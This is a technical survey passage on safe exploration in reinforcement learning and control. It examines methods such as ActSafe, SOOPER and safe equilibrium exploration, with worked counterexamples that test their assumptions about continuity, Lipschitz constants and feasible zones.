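*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) allows unbounded random disturbances, such as turbulence, whereas SageDynX assumes a hard limit on the noise. The learner chooses from a family of controllers with adjustable parameters and runs each one it chooses many times. It uses these runs to estimate the probability that the system is in the safe region at each moment and the probability that it ends where the operator can reset it. The learner accepts a controller if the lower confidence bounds on both probabilities are high enough.

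This method assumes continuity through the kernel and does not require the designer to know a Lipschitz constant. The distribution of states must change smoothly with the parameters, time and position, and the designer must know bounds on the RKHS norms of the two probability functions. The designer must also know from the start at least one controller that is safe and resettable.

The certificate covers each moment separately, so it is weaker than a guarantee that a whole run stays safe. Suppose a run has ten stages, and in each stage a different tenth of the runs briefly leaves the safe region. At least 90% of the runs are inside at every moment, but every run violates the constraint once. The certificate therefore does not guarantee safe exploration as defined so far.

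The theorem guarantees that exploration ends and that the estimates are accurate for all certified controllers. It does not show how many controllers the learner will certify, so it is not a proof of complete exploration. It also requires the number of runs per controller to grow faster than the number of controllers tried.

In the simulation, a point moving in a plane had to stay inside a square, and the learner tried 1,000 controls. The program estimated safety probabilities from 200 simulated paths. It kept the form of the certificate but treated the confidence multipliers as adjustable settings instead of using their theoretical values. With a 90% threshold, the mean squared error of the predicted safety probabilities was 0.70, whereas always predicting 50% would give at most 0.25. Predictions for controls far from the data fall towards zero, so the learned model rejects them. This is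 safe, but a low prediction there does not show that a control is dangerous.

### Certifying policies, or falling back on one

Two reinforcement learning methods limit the expected total cost of an episode instead of requiring safety at every step, and they reset the system between episodes.

ActSafe (Yarden As and colleagues, ICLR 2025) starts from known safe policies and adds those whose expected cost stays within the budget under every plausible model. It first explores with these policies, then maximises the reward. Wendl, As and colleagues point out in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) that ActSafe may perform poorly during exploration. The continuity assumption comes from the kernel that describes the dynamics. For tasks with camera images, ActSafe uses a neural-network model instead, so it still estimates costs pessimistically but loses the kernel-based error bound.

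Wendl and colleagues' algorithm, SOOPER, needs only one safe policy, which might come from a simulator or old data. Before each exploratory action, the learner adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the safe policy. It takes the action if the total is below the budget and otherwise follows the safe policy. The learner trains the exploratory policy in a learned simulation that ends whenever the safe policy would take over, so the exploratory policy learns to avoid a takeover if it can earn more reward safely. Wendl and colleagues also prove a bound on the total reward lost during learning.

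They state that the rule keeps the expected cost within the budget with high probability. It does when outcomes are predictable, but it can fail when they are random. Suppose the budget is 1, the learner knows the dynamics, and discounting is negligible. An exploratory action leads with equal probability to a state where the safe policy would incur a cost of 1.8 or to one where it would incur none. The estimated cost is 0.9, so the learner may take the action. After a good outcome it has incurred no cost, and the rule lets it take the same action again. Allowing this second attempt raises the expected cost to 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, which is over the budget. The learner could avoid this by adding up the predicted extra cost of each exploratory action, whether or not that cost occurs.

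The pessimistic estimate adds a penalty of λ times the model's uncertainty at each step, where

λ = C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n) · β/σ.

Here γ is the discount factor, n is the number of state variables, σ measures the noise, and C is the larger of the maximum cost per step and the kernel's upper bound. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 2 and σ = 0.1, λ is 5,940. An uncertainty of 0.001 then adds almost 6 to the estimated cost of every step, although the real cost is at most 1, so the learner would hardly ever explore.

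The theorem assumes known Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, reward and cost, but none of them appears in λ because the noise provides the smoothness that the penalty needs. Gaussian noise blurs the next state, so two slightly different predictions give almost the same distribution of outcomes, even if the future cost jumps between them. With less noise the distributions overlap less, so λ grows without limit as σ approaches zero.

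In practice, SOOPER models the dynamics with neural networks. Wendl and colleagues report that it was safer and performed better than other methods in simulated benchmarks, and they also tested it on real hardware. The neural-network version keeps the rule for falling back on the safe policy, but the theorem's RKHS bound does not determine how large β must be for a neural network.

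## February 2026: is continuity of the dynamics necessary?

Nearly all the methods so far use a Lipschitz constant, a kernel or both to enlarge their safe sets. In February 2026, Yang and colleagues set out to prove that safe exploration needs a continuity assumption about the dynamics. Their theorem and its corollary are correct apart from a small omission, but neither involves continuity. They bring it in after the corollary, in a sentence of prose that is true only if "continuity" covers any known relation between the outcomes of different state-action pairs.

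### The reasons earlier papers gave

Turchetta and colleagues called visiting only safe states without prior knowledge "an impossible task", and gave a discontinuous safety function as their example. Berkenkamp and colleagues wrote in their 2016 work on regions of attraction that safe learning is "of course, impossible without further assumptions".

In 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues gave two reasons for assuming that the dynamics are continuous. Discontinuous systems can change behaviour drastically, and a learner can expand its safe set only by generalising from what it has observed to states it has not visited.

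The remark about discontinuous systems explains why continuity is useful, but it does not show that continuity is necessary. A heater with a switch that cuts the power at 60 degrees has discontinuous dynamics, yet an engineer who knows about the switch can predict what happens above and below that temperature. Continuous dynamics can also change drastically. With L_f = 10,000, changing an action by 0.01 can move the next state by 100. The need to generalise is a better argument for an assumption like continuity.

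Bıyık and colleagues made a different point, that without any assumptions the learner cannot take even its first action, so they assumed an initial safe set. Continuity would not have been enough. Linear systems are always continuous, yet *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) shows that if such a system has two unknown parameters and the learner knows nothing about them, no first action is safe for all their possible values.

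Yang and colleagues object that almost all safe exploration methods assume some kind of continuity, but that earlier authors justified this assumption only intuitively. This fairly describes the passages above, and informal justifications have continued since. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) again gives the general reason that no policy can be certified as safe without structural assumptions.

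### When a feasible zone can grow

Yang and colleagues use an uncertain model f̂ that maps each state-action pair (x, u) to the set f̂(x, u) of next states the learner has not ruled out. The model is well calibrated if this set always contains the true next state. The model does not include probabilities because the learner must never violate the constraint, even when an unlikely outcome occurs.

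A zone is a set of state-action pairs. A zone Z is feasible under f̂ if it meets two conditions:

1. Every state in Z satisfies the constraint.
2. For every pair (x, u) in Z, every state in f̂(x, u) also appears in Z, so it has at least one action that belongs to Z.

A learner that takes only actions in Z therefore always has another action in Z available, and it stays safe indefinitely. It may still get stuck, since a state that leads only to itself can belong to a feasible zone. In this respect the definition is weaker than returnability.

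Combining two feasible zones gives another feasible zone, so each uncertain model has a largest one, the maximum feasible zone Z*(f̂).

Suppose a robot stands on a slope with three permitted positions, A, B and C from top to bottom, and a pit below C. Driving down always works, but driving up may fail because the wheels slip. At B, a slip leaves the robot where it is, but at C, it sends the robot into the pit.

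| State and action | Possible next states | In the maximum feasible zone? |
|---|---|---|
| A, down | B | yes |
| B, up | A or B | yes |
| B, down | C | no |
| C, up | B or the pit | no |

The robot can safely go back and forth between A and B, or spin its wheels at B. It must not drive down to C, because its only action there might end in the pit.

Yang and colleagues call a feasible zone Z expandable under f̂ if it is smaller than Z*(f̂). Their Theorem III.1 gives an equivalent condition. Z is expandable if and only if there is a nonempty set ΔZ of pairs outside Z such that

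- every state in ΔZ satisfies the constraint, and
- for every pair (x, u) in ΔZ, every state in f̂(x, u) appears in Z or in ΔZ.

If such a set exists, adding it to Z gives a larger feasible zone. Conversely, if Z is smaller than the maximum zone, the pairs missing from Z form a suitable ΔZ. The published theorem leaves out the word "nonempty", so the empty set would make every zone expandable. The proof works once the word is added.

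The pairs in ΔZ can depend on one another. Suppose the robot learns that driving up from C always leads to B. It can then add "C, up" and "B, down" together, although "B, down" would not be acceptable without a safe action at C.

Corollary III.1.1 considers a learner that has reached the maximum zone Z under its current model f̂₁. If Z is expandable under an updated model f̂₂, some pair outside Z must have a next state that f̂₁ allows and f̂₂ excludes. The new pairs ΔZ meet both conditions under f̂₂, but they cannot all meet both under f̂₁, because Z would then not be the maximum zone. Whether their states satisfy the constraint does not depend on the model, so for at least one of these pairs, f̂₁ must allow a next state outside both Z and ΔZ that f̂₂ excludes.

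In the example, the robot has to rule out the pit as an outcome of driving up from C. Learning what happens at B changes the model inside the zone, but that alone cannot make the zone grow.

For the zone to grow, the robot must rule out an outcome outside it, but doing so is not always enough. If the robot learned that driving up from C always ends in the pit, it would have ruled out the other outcome, B, but the zone would stay the same.

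### What observations inside the zone can rule out

The learner collects data only inside its zone, so it has to use these data to learn something about pairs outside. Yang and colleagues conclude that this is possible "only if the environment model exhibits some form of continuity". They do not prove this, and they go on to assume that the dynamics are Lipschitz.

To test the step, consider every way in which the robot's wheels could behave:

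| Where the wheels grip | Driving up from B leads to | Driving up from C leads to |
|---|---|---|
| At B and C | A | B |
| Only at B | A | the pit |
| Only at C | B | B |
| At neither | B | the pit |

Suppose the robot drives up from B and reaches A. The wheels grip at B, so only the top two rows remain possible. In one of them the robot still ends up in the pit, so it has learned nothing about C, and repeating the experiment would not help.

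The same thing happens in any system where the outcomes of different pairs are unrelated, meaning that every combination of the outcomes in f̂ is possible. If a candidate for the true dynamics fits all the data from inside the zone, we can change its outcome at any pair outside the zone to another that f̂ allows there, and the result is also a candidate that fits the data. The data therefore rule out none of the outcomes that f̂ allows outside the zone.

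In a finite system, taking a chance outside the zone would not help such a learner either. For every pair outside the maximum feasible zone, f̂ allows a sequence of outcomes that ends in a violation whatever the learner does next. Because the outcomes are unrelated, a single candidate can contain all these bad outcomes and still agree with the data. A learner that must be safe under every candidate therefore needs some link between outcomes to ever leave the zone.

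If the robot knows that the surface is the same at B and C, only the first and last rows of the table are possible. If it reaches A from B, the wheels must also grip at C, so the zone grows to include all four pairs. The learner makes this inference without any assumption about distances.

Continuity alone cannot be the missing assumption in this example, because every function on a finite set of states is Lipschitz for a large enough constant. Suppose neighbouring positions are one metre apart, the pit is one metre below C, and switching between "up" and "down" also counts as one metre. All four rows of the table are then Lipschitz with L = 3, so the robot cannot use this constant to rule out any of them.

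Knowing that L = 2 is valid would help. If the wheels gripped only at B, driving up from B would lead to A and driving up from C would lead to the pit, so two starts one metre apart would end three metres apart. L = 2 rules this out because it allows at most two metres. Once the robot had reached A from B, it could conclude that driving up from C is safe. Knowing only that the dynamics are continuous would not be enough, because all four possibilities are continuous.

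### Discontinuous models and distant analogies

A learner can also expand its zone when it knows that the dynamics are discontinuous. Suppose the state x must stay between 0 and 2, there are no actions to choose, and the designer knows that one of two models is correct:

| | Next state for x from 0 to 1 | Next state for x above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.5x | 0.2 |
| Model Q | 0.4x | 5 |

Both models jump at x = 1, so neither has a Lipschitz constant. Every starting state between 0 and 1 is safe under both. If the learner starts the system at 0.8, the next state is 0.40 under P and 0.32 under Q. A result of 0.40 shows that P is correct, and the learner can immediately certify every state up to 2 as safe, including those on the other side of the jump.

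This works only because the models differ somewhere in the safe region. If Q also predicted 0.5x for x up to 1, the learner could never tell whether a start at 1.5 leads to 0.2 or to 5.

*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) uses a condition of this type for a learner that knows a set of candidate constraint functions and chooses from a finite list of actions. The condition is that any two candidates differ by at least some Δ₀ > 0 on at least one action in the initial safe set. The learner repeats the safe action on which the remaining candidates disagree most until only one candidate is left. This does not require a distance between actions.

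The analogies of Roderick and colleagues link state-action pairs that may be far apart, such as the same step on a low tightrope and on a high one. For exploration to reach a near-optimal policy, they assume that there are enough analogies to certify a way back from each new pair. Each pair on the way back must have a counterpart in the current safe set whose outcome probabilities, after the outcomes are matched, differ from its own by at most τ/4 in total, where τ is a known lower bound on the probability of any possible outcome. This difference is too small for one pair to have a possible outcome that its counterpart lacks. They argue that without this assumption the learner might get stuck with a poor policy forever.

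### Linear dynamics

*Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a learner can gain from knowing the form of the dynamics. It studies systems whose next state is Ax, where the current state x is a list of n numbers and A is an unknown n × n matrix. The learner knows a safe region S and a set of matrices that contains A, both defined by linear inequalities.

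In the one-step version of the problem, the learner picks a starting state, observes the next state exactly and then resets the system. It may start at x only if x is in S and every matrix that still fits the data maps x into S. The goal is to identify A completely.

The algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. If only one matrix fits the data, return it.
2. Otherwise, look for a safe starting state that is not a combination of the earlier ones. Among the safe states, prefer those with a low starting cost.
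3. If there is no such state, report that safe learning is impossible.
4. Otherwise, start the system there and add the result to the data.

Ahmadi and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds A whenever any safe method could, and that it needs at most n measurements. The algorithm can carry out each step with linear programming, a standard and efficient form of optimisation.

The bound of n measurements follows from linearity. If the learner has measured Ax₁ and Ax₂, it can compute the result for every linear combination of x₁ and x₂, however far that combination is from either state. Results for n linearly independent starting states therefore determine the whole matrix A. The proof of impossibility uses the same fact. If every safe starting state is a linear combination of those already measured, the learner can predict every result it could safely observe. Further safe measurements then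 rule out no more matrices, and the set of safe starting states never grows.

One of their examples has two state variables, both of which must stay between 1 and 3. The diagonal entries of A are between 1 and 2, and the other two are between 0 and 1. At first, the only safe starting state is (1, 1), because anything larger could push one of the variables above 3.

The system moves from (1, 1) to (1, 2). The entries in the first row of A must therefore add up to 1, which is possible only if they are 1 and 0. Those in the second row add up to 2, so they are t and 2 − t for some t between 0 and 1. The learner can calculate that a start at (2, 1) leads to (2, 2 + t), which is safe for every possible t. It starts there and observes (2, 3), so t = 1, which determines the whole matrix.

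A Lipschitz constant alone would not have allowed the second measurement. The observed state (1, 2) lies on the edge of the safe region, because the first variable is at its lower limit. A ball around it of any positive radius contains unsafe states, so the learner cannot certify any new starting state from this observation, even with the smallest valid constant. The learner gets its new information from linearity, a much stronger assumption. Linear functions are continuous, so this is not an example of learning without continuity.

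Ahmadi and colleagues also ran the algorithm on 100 random systems with four state variables, and it recovered every matrix in four measurements. This was guaranteed because safe starts were known in every direction before any measurement. All the matrix entries were between −4 and 4 and all the variables had to stay between −1 and 1, so any start was safe if the absolute values of its coordinates summed to at most 0.25. The more informative result is the average cost of the chosen starts (lower is better), which was −1.22 when the algorithm used each result to choose the next start and −0.77 when it chose them all in advance.

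One-step safety is weaker than the safety Yang and colleagues require, since without a reset the system might leave the region on the second step. The impossibility result still carries over, because a learner that cannot identify A with one-step experiments cannot do so with longer ones that must stay safe throughout.

### Continuity without a known constant

Suppose a learner knows the next state f(x) exactly for every x from −1 to 1, and knows that f is continuous but has no Lipschitz constant for it. It can infer nothing about f(1.01). If f(1) = 0.5, a straight line from there can reach any value at 1.01 while keeping f continuous. Reaching 50.5 takes a slope of 5,000. This extended function has a Lipschitz constant, so knowing that some constant exists does not help. Knowing that f is infinitely differentiable does not help either, because such functions can agree everywhere on the interval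 and still take any value at 1.01.

Yang and colleagues formally assume only that a constant L_f exists. However, their SEE algorithm takes as input a number L, which they say must be at least L_f. Without L, the algorithm cannot rule out any outcomes.

With L = 2, f(1.01) must be within 0.02 of 0.5. By the test in Theorem III.1, the learner can add every state up to 1.5 at once, provided these states satisfy the constraint. From 1.5, the next state is between −0.5 and 1.5, which is inside the enlarged zone, and the range is narrower for the other new states.

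Even a valid Lipschitz constant may not be enough to expand the zone. If f(1) = 1 instead and L = 2, a start at 1 + r could lead to 1 + 2r, which lies beyond any zone that ends at 1 + r, so the zone cannot grow to the right.

Sridharan and Yoo give another example, in which an action a is safe if the unknown linear function w · a is at most 0. The learner knows that the length of w is at most 1, so every candidate function is Lipschitz with constant 1. The initial safe set contains only a = 0, where every candidate equals 0. The learner therefore gains no information from measuring there and can never try another action.

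Continuity can help even without a Lipschitz constant when it is combined with other knowledge. For example, suppose the next state is known to be either 0.2 or 5 from every state in an interval. Continuous dynamics cannot switch between the two values within the interval, so one observation there determines the next state for the whole interval.

### Data from outside the zone

Yang and colleagues' argument also assumes that the learner gets data only by acting inside its zone. The robot on the slope could instead use a camera to check for ice at C. It would then need to know how ice affects its wheels, but it would not need any relation between B and C.

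A person could also demonstrate what happens at C. Bıyık and colleagues mention methods that use such demonstrations to avoid unsafe states, but note that demonstrations are hard to record for robots with many joints. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), a paper on avoiding catastrophic actions, cites some work in which the learner can ask a mentor a limited number of questions.

If the outcomes are linked, a learner can sometimes leave its maximum feasible zone safely without outside help. Suppose a robot knows that one of two maps is correct. On map 1, a chute leads to room P, whose only exit leads back to the start, while the exit from room Q leads to a pit. On map 2, the chute leads to Q, whose only exit leads back to the start, while the exit from P leads to the pit. The uncertain model lists both the start and the pit as possible outcomes for each exit, so no feasible zone can include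 the chute. But the robot can safely take it, because landing in P shows that map 1 is correct and landing in Q shows that map 2 is correct, and in either case the exit is safe.

An uncertain model stores the possible outcomes of each pair separately, so it does not record that P goes with one map and Q with the other. Restricting exploration to feasible zones is safe but can be stricter than necessary.

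A weaker safety requirement would also change the conclusion. Sridharan and Yoo consider learners that may violate the constraint as long as the total violation grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Such a learner can choose any action that is safe under at least one remaining candidate and learn from its mistakes. If the set of candidates is simple enough, the learner needs no special assumption about the initial safe set.

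### What is necessary and what is sufficient

Sridharan and Yoo had already proved an impossibility result for learners without dynamics in 2024. Suppose a learner starts with a set of safe actions and knows the exact value of the constraint function for each, but every other action is unsafe under at least one candidate function that agrees with these values. Then the learner can never leave the initial set. If the best action in that set has a loss at least c higher per round than the best safe action overall, the learner's total loss over T rounds is at least cT higher than that of the best safe action. The proof holds for any set of candidates and does not use continuity.

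A similar condition applies to unknown dynamics. Let F be the set of dynamics that the learner considers possible, and let F_Z contain those that agree with the true dynamics on every pair in the zone Z. After exploring Z completely, the learner must still allow for every next state that some member of F_Z predicts. The zone can grow if these predictions satisfy the test in Theorem III.1 for some nonempty ΔZ. Otherwise, a learner that relies on feasible zones has to stop. F can consist of functions with a known Lipschitz constant, linear functions or a short list of discontinuous models.

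Yang and colleagues proved that a maximum feasible zone can grow only after the learner rules out an outcome outside it. If all the data come from inside the zone, the learner must therefore know something that relates the dynamics inside to those outside. Continuity of the true dynamics does not help a learner that doesn't know how fast they can change and has no other way to relate the two.

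## February 2026: how far exploration can go under a given Lipschitz constant

In the same paper, Yang and colleagues present safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), an algorithm for finding how far a learner can get if it knows a Lipschitz constant L for the dynamics. SEE starts from an uncertain model, which lists the possible next states for every state-action pair, and repeats two steps:

1. Find the largest feasible zone under the current model.
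2. Observe the true outcome of every pair in that zone, then delete every outcome that the observations and L rule out.

They call the result of step 2 the least uncertain model. Shorter lists of outcomes can make a larger zone feasible, and a larger zone provides more observations. When neither the zone nor the model changes any more, SEE has reached what they call the equilibrium of safe exploration.

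### Which outcomes SEE can delete

A transition is a state-action pair together with one of its possible next states. SEE deletes a transition if the pair is in the zone and the learner has observed a different next state for it. SEE also deletes a transition if no function with Lipschitz constant L maps the pair to that next state and every other pair to a next state the model lists for it.

The second condition can be written as a graph problem. Each transition is a node, and two nodes are connected if they belong to different pairs and their next states are at most L times as far apart as the pairs. A complete candidate for the dynamics is then a clique, meaning a group of nodes that are all connected to one another, with one node per pair. With N pairs, a transition can stay only if it belongs to a clique of N nodes.

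In the earlier example of the robot on a slope, let L = 2. At first every transition belongs to a clique, because the wheels might slip at both positions. After the robot drives up from B and reaches A, SEE deletes B as an outcome of that action. The pit then no longer belongs to any clique, so SEE deletes it too, and the zone grows to all four pairs.

If L is valid and the initial model contains every true outcome, the true dynamics always form a clique, so SEE never deletes a true transition. If L is too small, SEE may delete every outcome of a state-action pair, leaving an empty list. The pair would then meet the definition of a feasible zone if its state satisfies the constraint, because an empty list contains no unsafe state. A program should stop when it finds an empty list, since this proves that L or the initial model is wrong.

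### The risky Bellman equation

To find the largest feasible zone, SEE gives each pair a number G(x, u). If x violates the constraint, G(x, u) = 1. Otherwise,

G(x, u) = γ · max over x′ in f̂(x, u) of [min over u′ of G(x′, u′)],

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Yang and colleagues call this the risky Bellman equation. The maximum assumes the worst possible outcome, and the minimum assumes that the learner then picks the best action. If the worst case leads to a violation after n steps, G is γⁿ. If the learner can avoid a violation forever, G is 0, so the pairs with G = 0 form the largest feasible zone.

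With γ = 0.9, the pit in the robot example has value 1. While the pit is still a possible outcome, driving up from C has value 0.9 and driving down from B has value 0.81. The other two pairs have value 0.

The program solves the equation by repeatedly applying its right-hand side. Each application shrinks the largest difference between any two guesses to at most γ times its size, so there is only one solution and the values converge to it from any starting guess. On a finite grid, a program that starts with zeros everywhere reaches the exact solution after finitely many rounds, but if it starts with ones, the values of safe pairs shrink towards 0 without ever reaching it.

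### What the convergence theorem covers

SEE only deletes transitions, so the model can only get more precise and the zone can only grow. To prove the second claim, let Z_k be the zone in round k and f̂_k the model at the end of that round. Z_k is feasible under the previous model, f̂_{k−1}. Every list in f̂_k is contained in the corresponding list in f̂_{k−1}, so Z_k is also feasible under f̂_k. The next zone is the largest feasible one under f̂_k, so it contains Z_k. The model indices in the published proof are off by one round, but the argument holds.

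The convergence theorem states that if a round changes neither the zone nor the model, the two form an equilibrium. It does not show that SEE ever reaches such a round. For finite spaces, Yang and colleagues add that there are only finitely many zones and models. Their argument can be strengthened because if the zone stays the same, the learner gets no new observations, so the model stays the same too. Every round before the end must therefore add at least one pair, and the zone can grow at most N times.

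In a continuous space, SEE may never stop. Suppose the state must stay between −2 and 2, there are no actions to choose, and L = 2. The true next state is x/2 for x from 0 to 1 and 1.5x − 1 for x from 1 to 2, with the mirror image for negative x. If the first zone runs from −1 to 1, the next ones extend to ±1.5, ±1.75, ±1.875 and so on. Each round halves the remaining distance to the limit on each side.

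There can also be more than one equilibrium. With L = 3 in the robot example, the pit remains possible and SEE stops with two pairs. But if the wheels do grip at C, all four pairs also form an equilibrium, because the definition assumes that the learner has observed every outcome in the zone, however it got there. The largest feasible zone under the true dynamics always belongs to an equilibrium.

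SEE stops at the smallest equilibrium. The model in any other equilibrium is part of the initial model, so that equilibrium's zone contains SEE's first zone. Its model therefore reflects all the observations that SEE makes there, so its zone also contains SEE's next zone, and the same argument applies to each later zone. A learner that stays inside feasible zones and uses only L and the initial model cannot go beyond the smallest equilibrium. A learner that also tracks which outcomes go together, as in the earlier example with two maps, can sometimes go further.

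### Is the exact test hard?

In theory, the correct way to delete transitions is to search for cliques of N nodes. Yang and colleagues say that this is equivalent to the clique decision problem, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. They argue that a program that could decide whether to delete any given transition could also decide whether the graph of an uncertain model has an N-clique.

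This does not prove hardness, because the clique problem is NP-hard for arbitrary graphs, while the edges in these graphs are determined by distances. Under the paper's assumptions, the true dynamics always form an N-clique, so any hardness must lie in deciding whether a particular transition belongs to one.

With a single state variable, it is easy to check whether a transition belongs to an N-clique. An algorithm can fix that transition and repeatedly delete any other transition that has no partner left in some pair's list. If a list becomes empty, the fixed transition belongs to no N-clique. Otherwise, the lowest remaining outcomes of all the pairs form an N-clique. If a and b are two of these outcomes, with a ≤ b, then a has a close enough partner b′ in b's list. Because b is the lowest outcome left in that list, a ≤ b ≤ b′, so b is close enough to a as well.

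The problem can be hard with two state variables. In *Computing Minimum Diameter Color-Spanning Sets*, Fleischer and Xu (2010) prove that, given coloured points in a plane, it is NP-hard to find the set with the smallest straight-line diameter that includes every colour. This becomes a problem about dynamics if each colour is assigned an action that can lead to any point of that colour, and all the actions are equally far apart. An N-clique then exists exactly when some set with one point of each colour has a small enough diameter. Adding one more action, and a distant outcome available to every action, ensures that some candidate always exists without making the question easier. However, placing many actions equally far apart takes almost as many action variables as there are actions, so the construction leaves open whether the exact test is hard for systems with one action variable, like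 those in the paper's experiments.

### The pairwise test

SEE's practical version deletes a transition if some other pair has no outcome left that is close enough to it, and repeats this until nothing changes. The true transitions are always close enough to one another, so this test never deletes them. It may keep impossible outcomes, which can make the zone smaller than necessary but not unsafe.

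The test can miss something, as an example with three pairs P, Q and R shows. Each pair is one unit from the others, there is one state variable, and L = 2, so the outcomes of any two pairs can differ by at most 2.

| Pair | Outcomes still listed |
|---|---|
| P | 0, 4, 7 |
| Q | 1, 6 |
| R | 2, 8 |

Outcome 4 for P passes the test because it has a partner in each of the other lists, 6 for Q and 2 for R. But 6 and 2 differ by 4, so P cannot lead to 4. Every other outcome also has partners, so the test deletes nothing. Fixing P at 4 and running the test again would reveal the contradiction, but this approach would require a separate run for each transition.

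In more general settings, even larger groups may not be enough. *Sharp finiteness principles for Lipschitz selections* (2017) studies functions whose value at each point must come from a given set. One may have to check groups of four points if the sets are line segments in a plane, and groups of eight if they are two-dimensional sets in a space with at least three dimensions.

For N pairs with at most M possible outcomes each, the pairwise test takes on the order of N³M³ steps in the worst case. The double integrator, one of the paper's three simulated systems, has 6,355 pairs with up to 13 outcomes each in the default setting, which gives about 560 trillion steps. A program that keeps count of each transition's remaining partners would need on the order of N²M² steps, or about 7 billion. For larger systems, Yang and colleagues suggest representing the zone and the model with neural networks,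 but the proofs would not cover a network that dropped a true outcome.

### When intersecting balls is enough

Bıyık and colleagues found the possible outcomes of an untried action by intersecting balls around observed next states. SEE also compares untried state-action pairs with one another, but this sometimes gives no further information.

Kirszbraun's theorem identifies such a case. *Definable versions of theorems by Kirszbraun and Helly* (Aschenbrenner and Fischer, 2009) states that any Lipschitz function from a subset of m-dimensional space to n-dimensional space can be extended to all of m-dimensional space with the same Lipschitz constant, if distances are Euclidean.

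Suppose the observations are exact and the initial model allows untried pairs to lead anywhere. Then any next state x′ in the intersection of the balls, together with the observations, satisfies the Lipschitz condition for every two transitions. By Kirszbraun's theorem, some function with constant L passes through all of them, so no method can rule out x′ from the same information. The intersection is therefore the least uncertain model. This remains true if the states fill a box, because moving each value that lies outside the box to the nearest point in it never increases the distance between two values.

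The 2019 method does not meet these conditions, because it adds the effects of changing the state and the action instead of using one straight-line distance. Suppose both constants are 1 and there are two state variables. The learner has tried the same action one unit to the left and one unit to the right of a state, and landed at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). In the state between them, an action that differs by 1 is at distance 2 from both observations, so the outcome (0, 1.7) lies within both balls. But the original action in the middle state must lead within 1 of both observed outcomes, so it must lead to (0, 0). The new action must then land within 1 of (0, 0), which excludes (0, 1.7). SEE's pairwise test rules out this outcome because it also checks the middle state with the original action, even though that pair is untried.

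On a grid, a function that satisfies the Lipschitz condition may still have no Lipschitz extension. *Kirszbraun-type Theorems For Graphs* (Chandgotia, Pak and Tassy, 2017) gives an example with four points on a square grid, where distance is the number of steps. Every pair of points satisfies the condition, but no grid value works for the point in the middle.

The same can happen with straight-line distance. If inputs and outputs are whole numbers, L = 0.5 and f(0) = 0, then the ball for input 2 contains the value 1. But f(1) must be within 0.5 of 0, so f(1) = 0, and by the same reasoning f(2) = 0. SEE can therefore delete more outcomes than the balls alone. The deletion is safe only if L is valid for the dynamics after rounding to the grid. The function x/2 has Lipschitz constant 0.5, but after rounding, some neighbouring inputs have outputs that differ by 1, so the rounded function's constant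 is at least 1.

### The experiments

Yang and colleagues tested SEE on three simulated systems: a double integrator (a point with a position and a speed, where the action changes the speed), a pendulum, and a unicycle that has to avoid an obstacle. The table shows how much SEE found of the largest zone that is feasible under the true dynamics. The default L is 1.73 for the double integrator and 3 overall for the pendulum, which also has separate default constants of 3 for the state and 2 for the action.

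| System and setting | Rounds | Share of the true zone found |
|---|---|---|
| Double integrator, L = 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| Double integrator, L = 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| Double integrator, L = 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| Double integrator, L = 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |
| Double integrator, smaller known region | 2 | 0.44% |
| Pendulum, default | 14 | 52.05% |
| Pendulum, L = 4 | 1 | 8.55% |
| Pendulum, action constant 3 | 5 | 9.88% |
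| Pendulum, less precise initial model | 6 | 10.10% |
| Unicycle | 10 | 95.78% |

On the double integrator, the learner lost almost the entire zone when L was about 15% too large. The drop is probably so sudden because of the grid. When L is 1.73 or 1.90, an observation one grid step away leaves at most 9 possible next states. At L = 2 it leaves up to 13, as many as the initial model allowed. With so little new information, the learner could not certify enough new pairs to continue exploring.

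Rounding L down is worse, because it can make the certificate invalid. The paper gives the double integrator's true constant as 1.73, but the exact value is √3, about 1.7321. From the origin with action 0, the system stays at the origin, and from (1, 2) with action 1, it moves to (3, 3). These outcomes are 4.243 apart, but L = 1.73 allows only 4.238, so a program that used 1.73 literally could delete a true transition.

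Yang and colleagues recommend starting with an overestimate of L and lowering it until SEE finds a reasonable zone, without going below the true constant. An engineer who gets stuck at L = 2 would have a strong reason to lower it, but couldn't tell from the size of the zone when L had become too small.

For the pendulum, raising the state constant from 3 to 4 made no difference, but raising the action constant from 2 to 3 cut the share of the true zone that SEE found from 52% to under 10%. Yang and colleagues give two possible reasons why SEE missed almost half of the zone under the default settings: the learner could not safely explore further with the information it had, or the pairwise test kept too many impossible outcomes. An exact test on a smaller pendulum grid could help distinguish between these explanations.

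The pendulum's published equation also conflicts with its Lipschitz constants. Increasing the torque by one unit changes the next angular speed by 0.9 radians per second, or 4.5 grid steps, but the default settings allow only 3 steps overall and 2 for the action. The conflict remains when measured in radians, because the next speed changes by up to 4.41 for each radian of angle and the state constant is 3. Either the paper misprints a setting or the theorem does not cover these runs.

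The unicycle example shows that SEE can handle three state variables, with 35,805 state-action pairs. The safety problem is easier than it may seem, because the unicycle always moves to the right, so it only has to get past the obstacle once and would leave the grid within about 11 steps.

The number of rounds is also a poor estimate of the number of trials. In each round, the program fills in the true outcome of every pair in the zone, which can mean thousands of observations. To observe those outcomes, a real learner would have to start in each pair's state or travel there.

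### What zero violations means here

SEE violated no constraint in the experiments, but Yang and colleagues built the initial models from the true dynamics. For most state-action pairs, the set of possible next states was a ball centred on the true next state. For the double integrator and the pendulum, they also gave the learner the exact dynamics near the origin. Even with the smaller known region in the table, the learner had exact outcomes for states and actions within 1 of the origin.

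The initial models contained the truth by design, so the proofs rule out violations if L is valid. Observing no violations is a useful check of the program, but it does not show that an engineer could build a model that contains the truth for an unfamiliar machine. For real systems, Yang and colleagues suggest ranges for physical quantities such as mass and friction, or statistical models calibrated on earlier data. Ranges work if the equations are right and the true values lie inside the ranges. A statistical model would usually contain the truth only with some probability.

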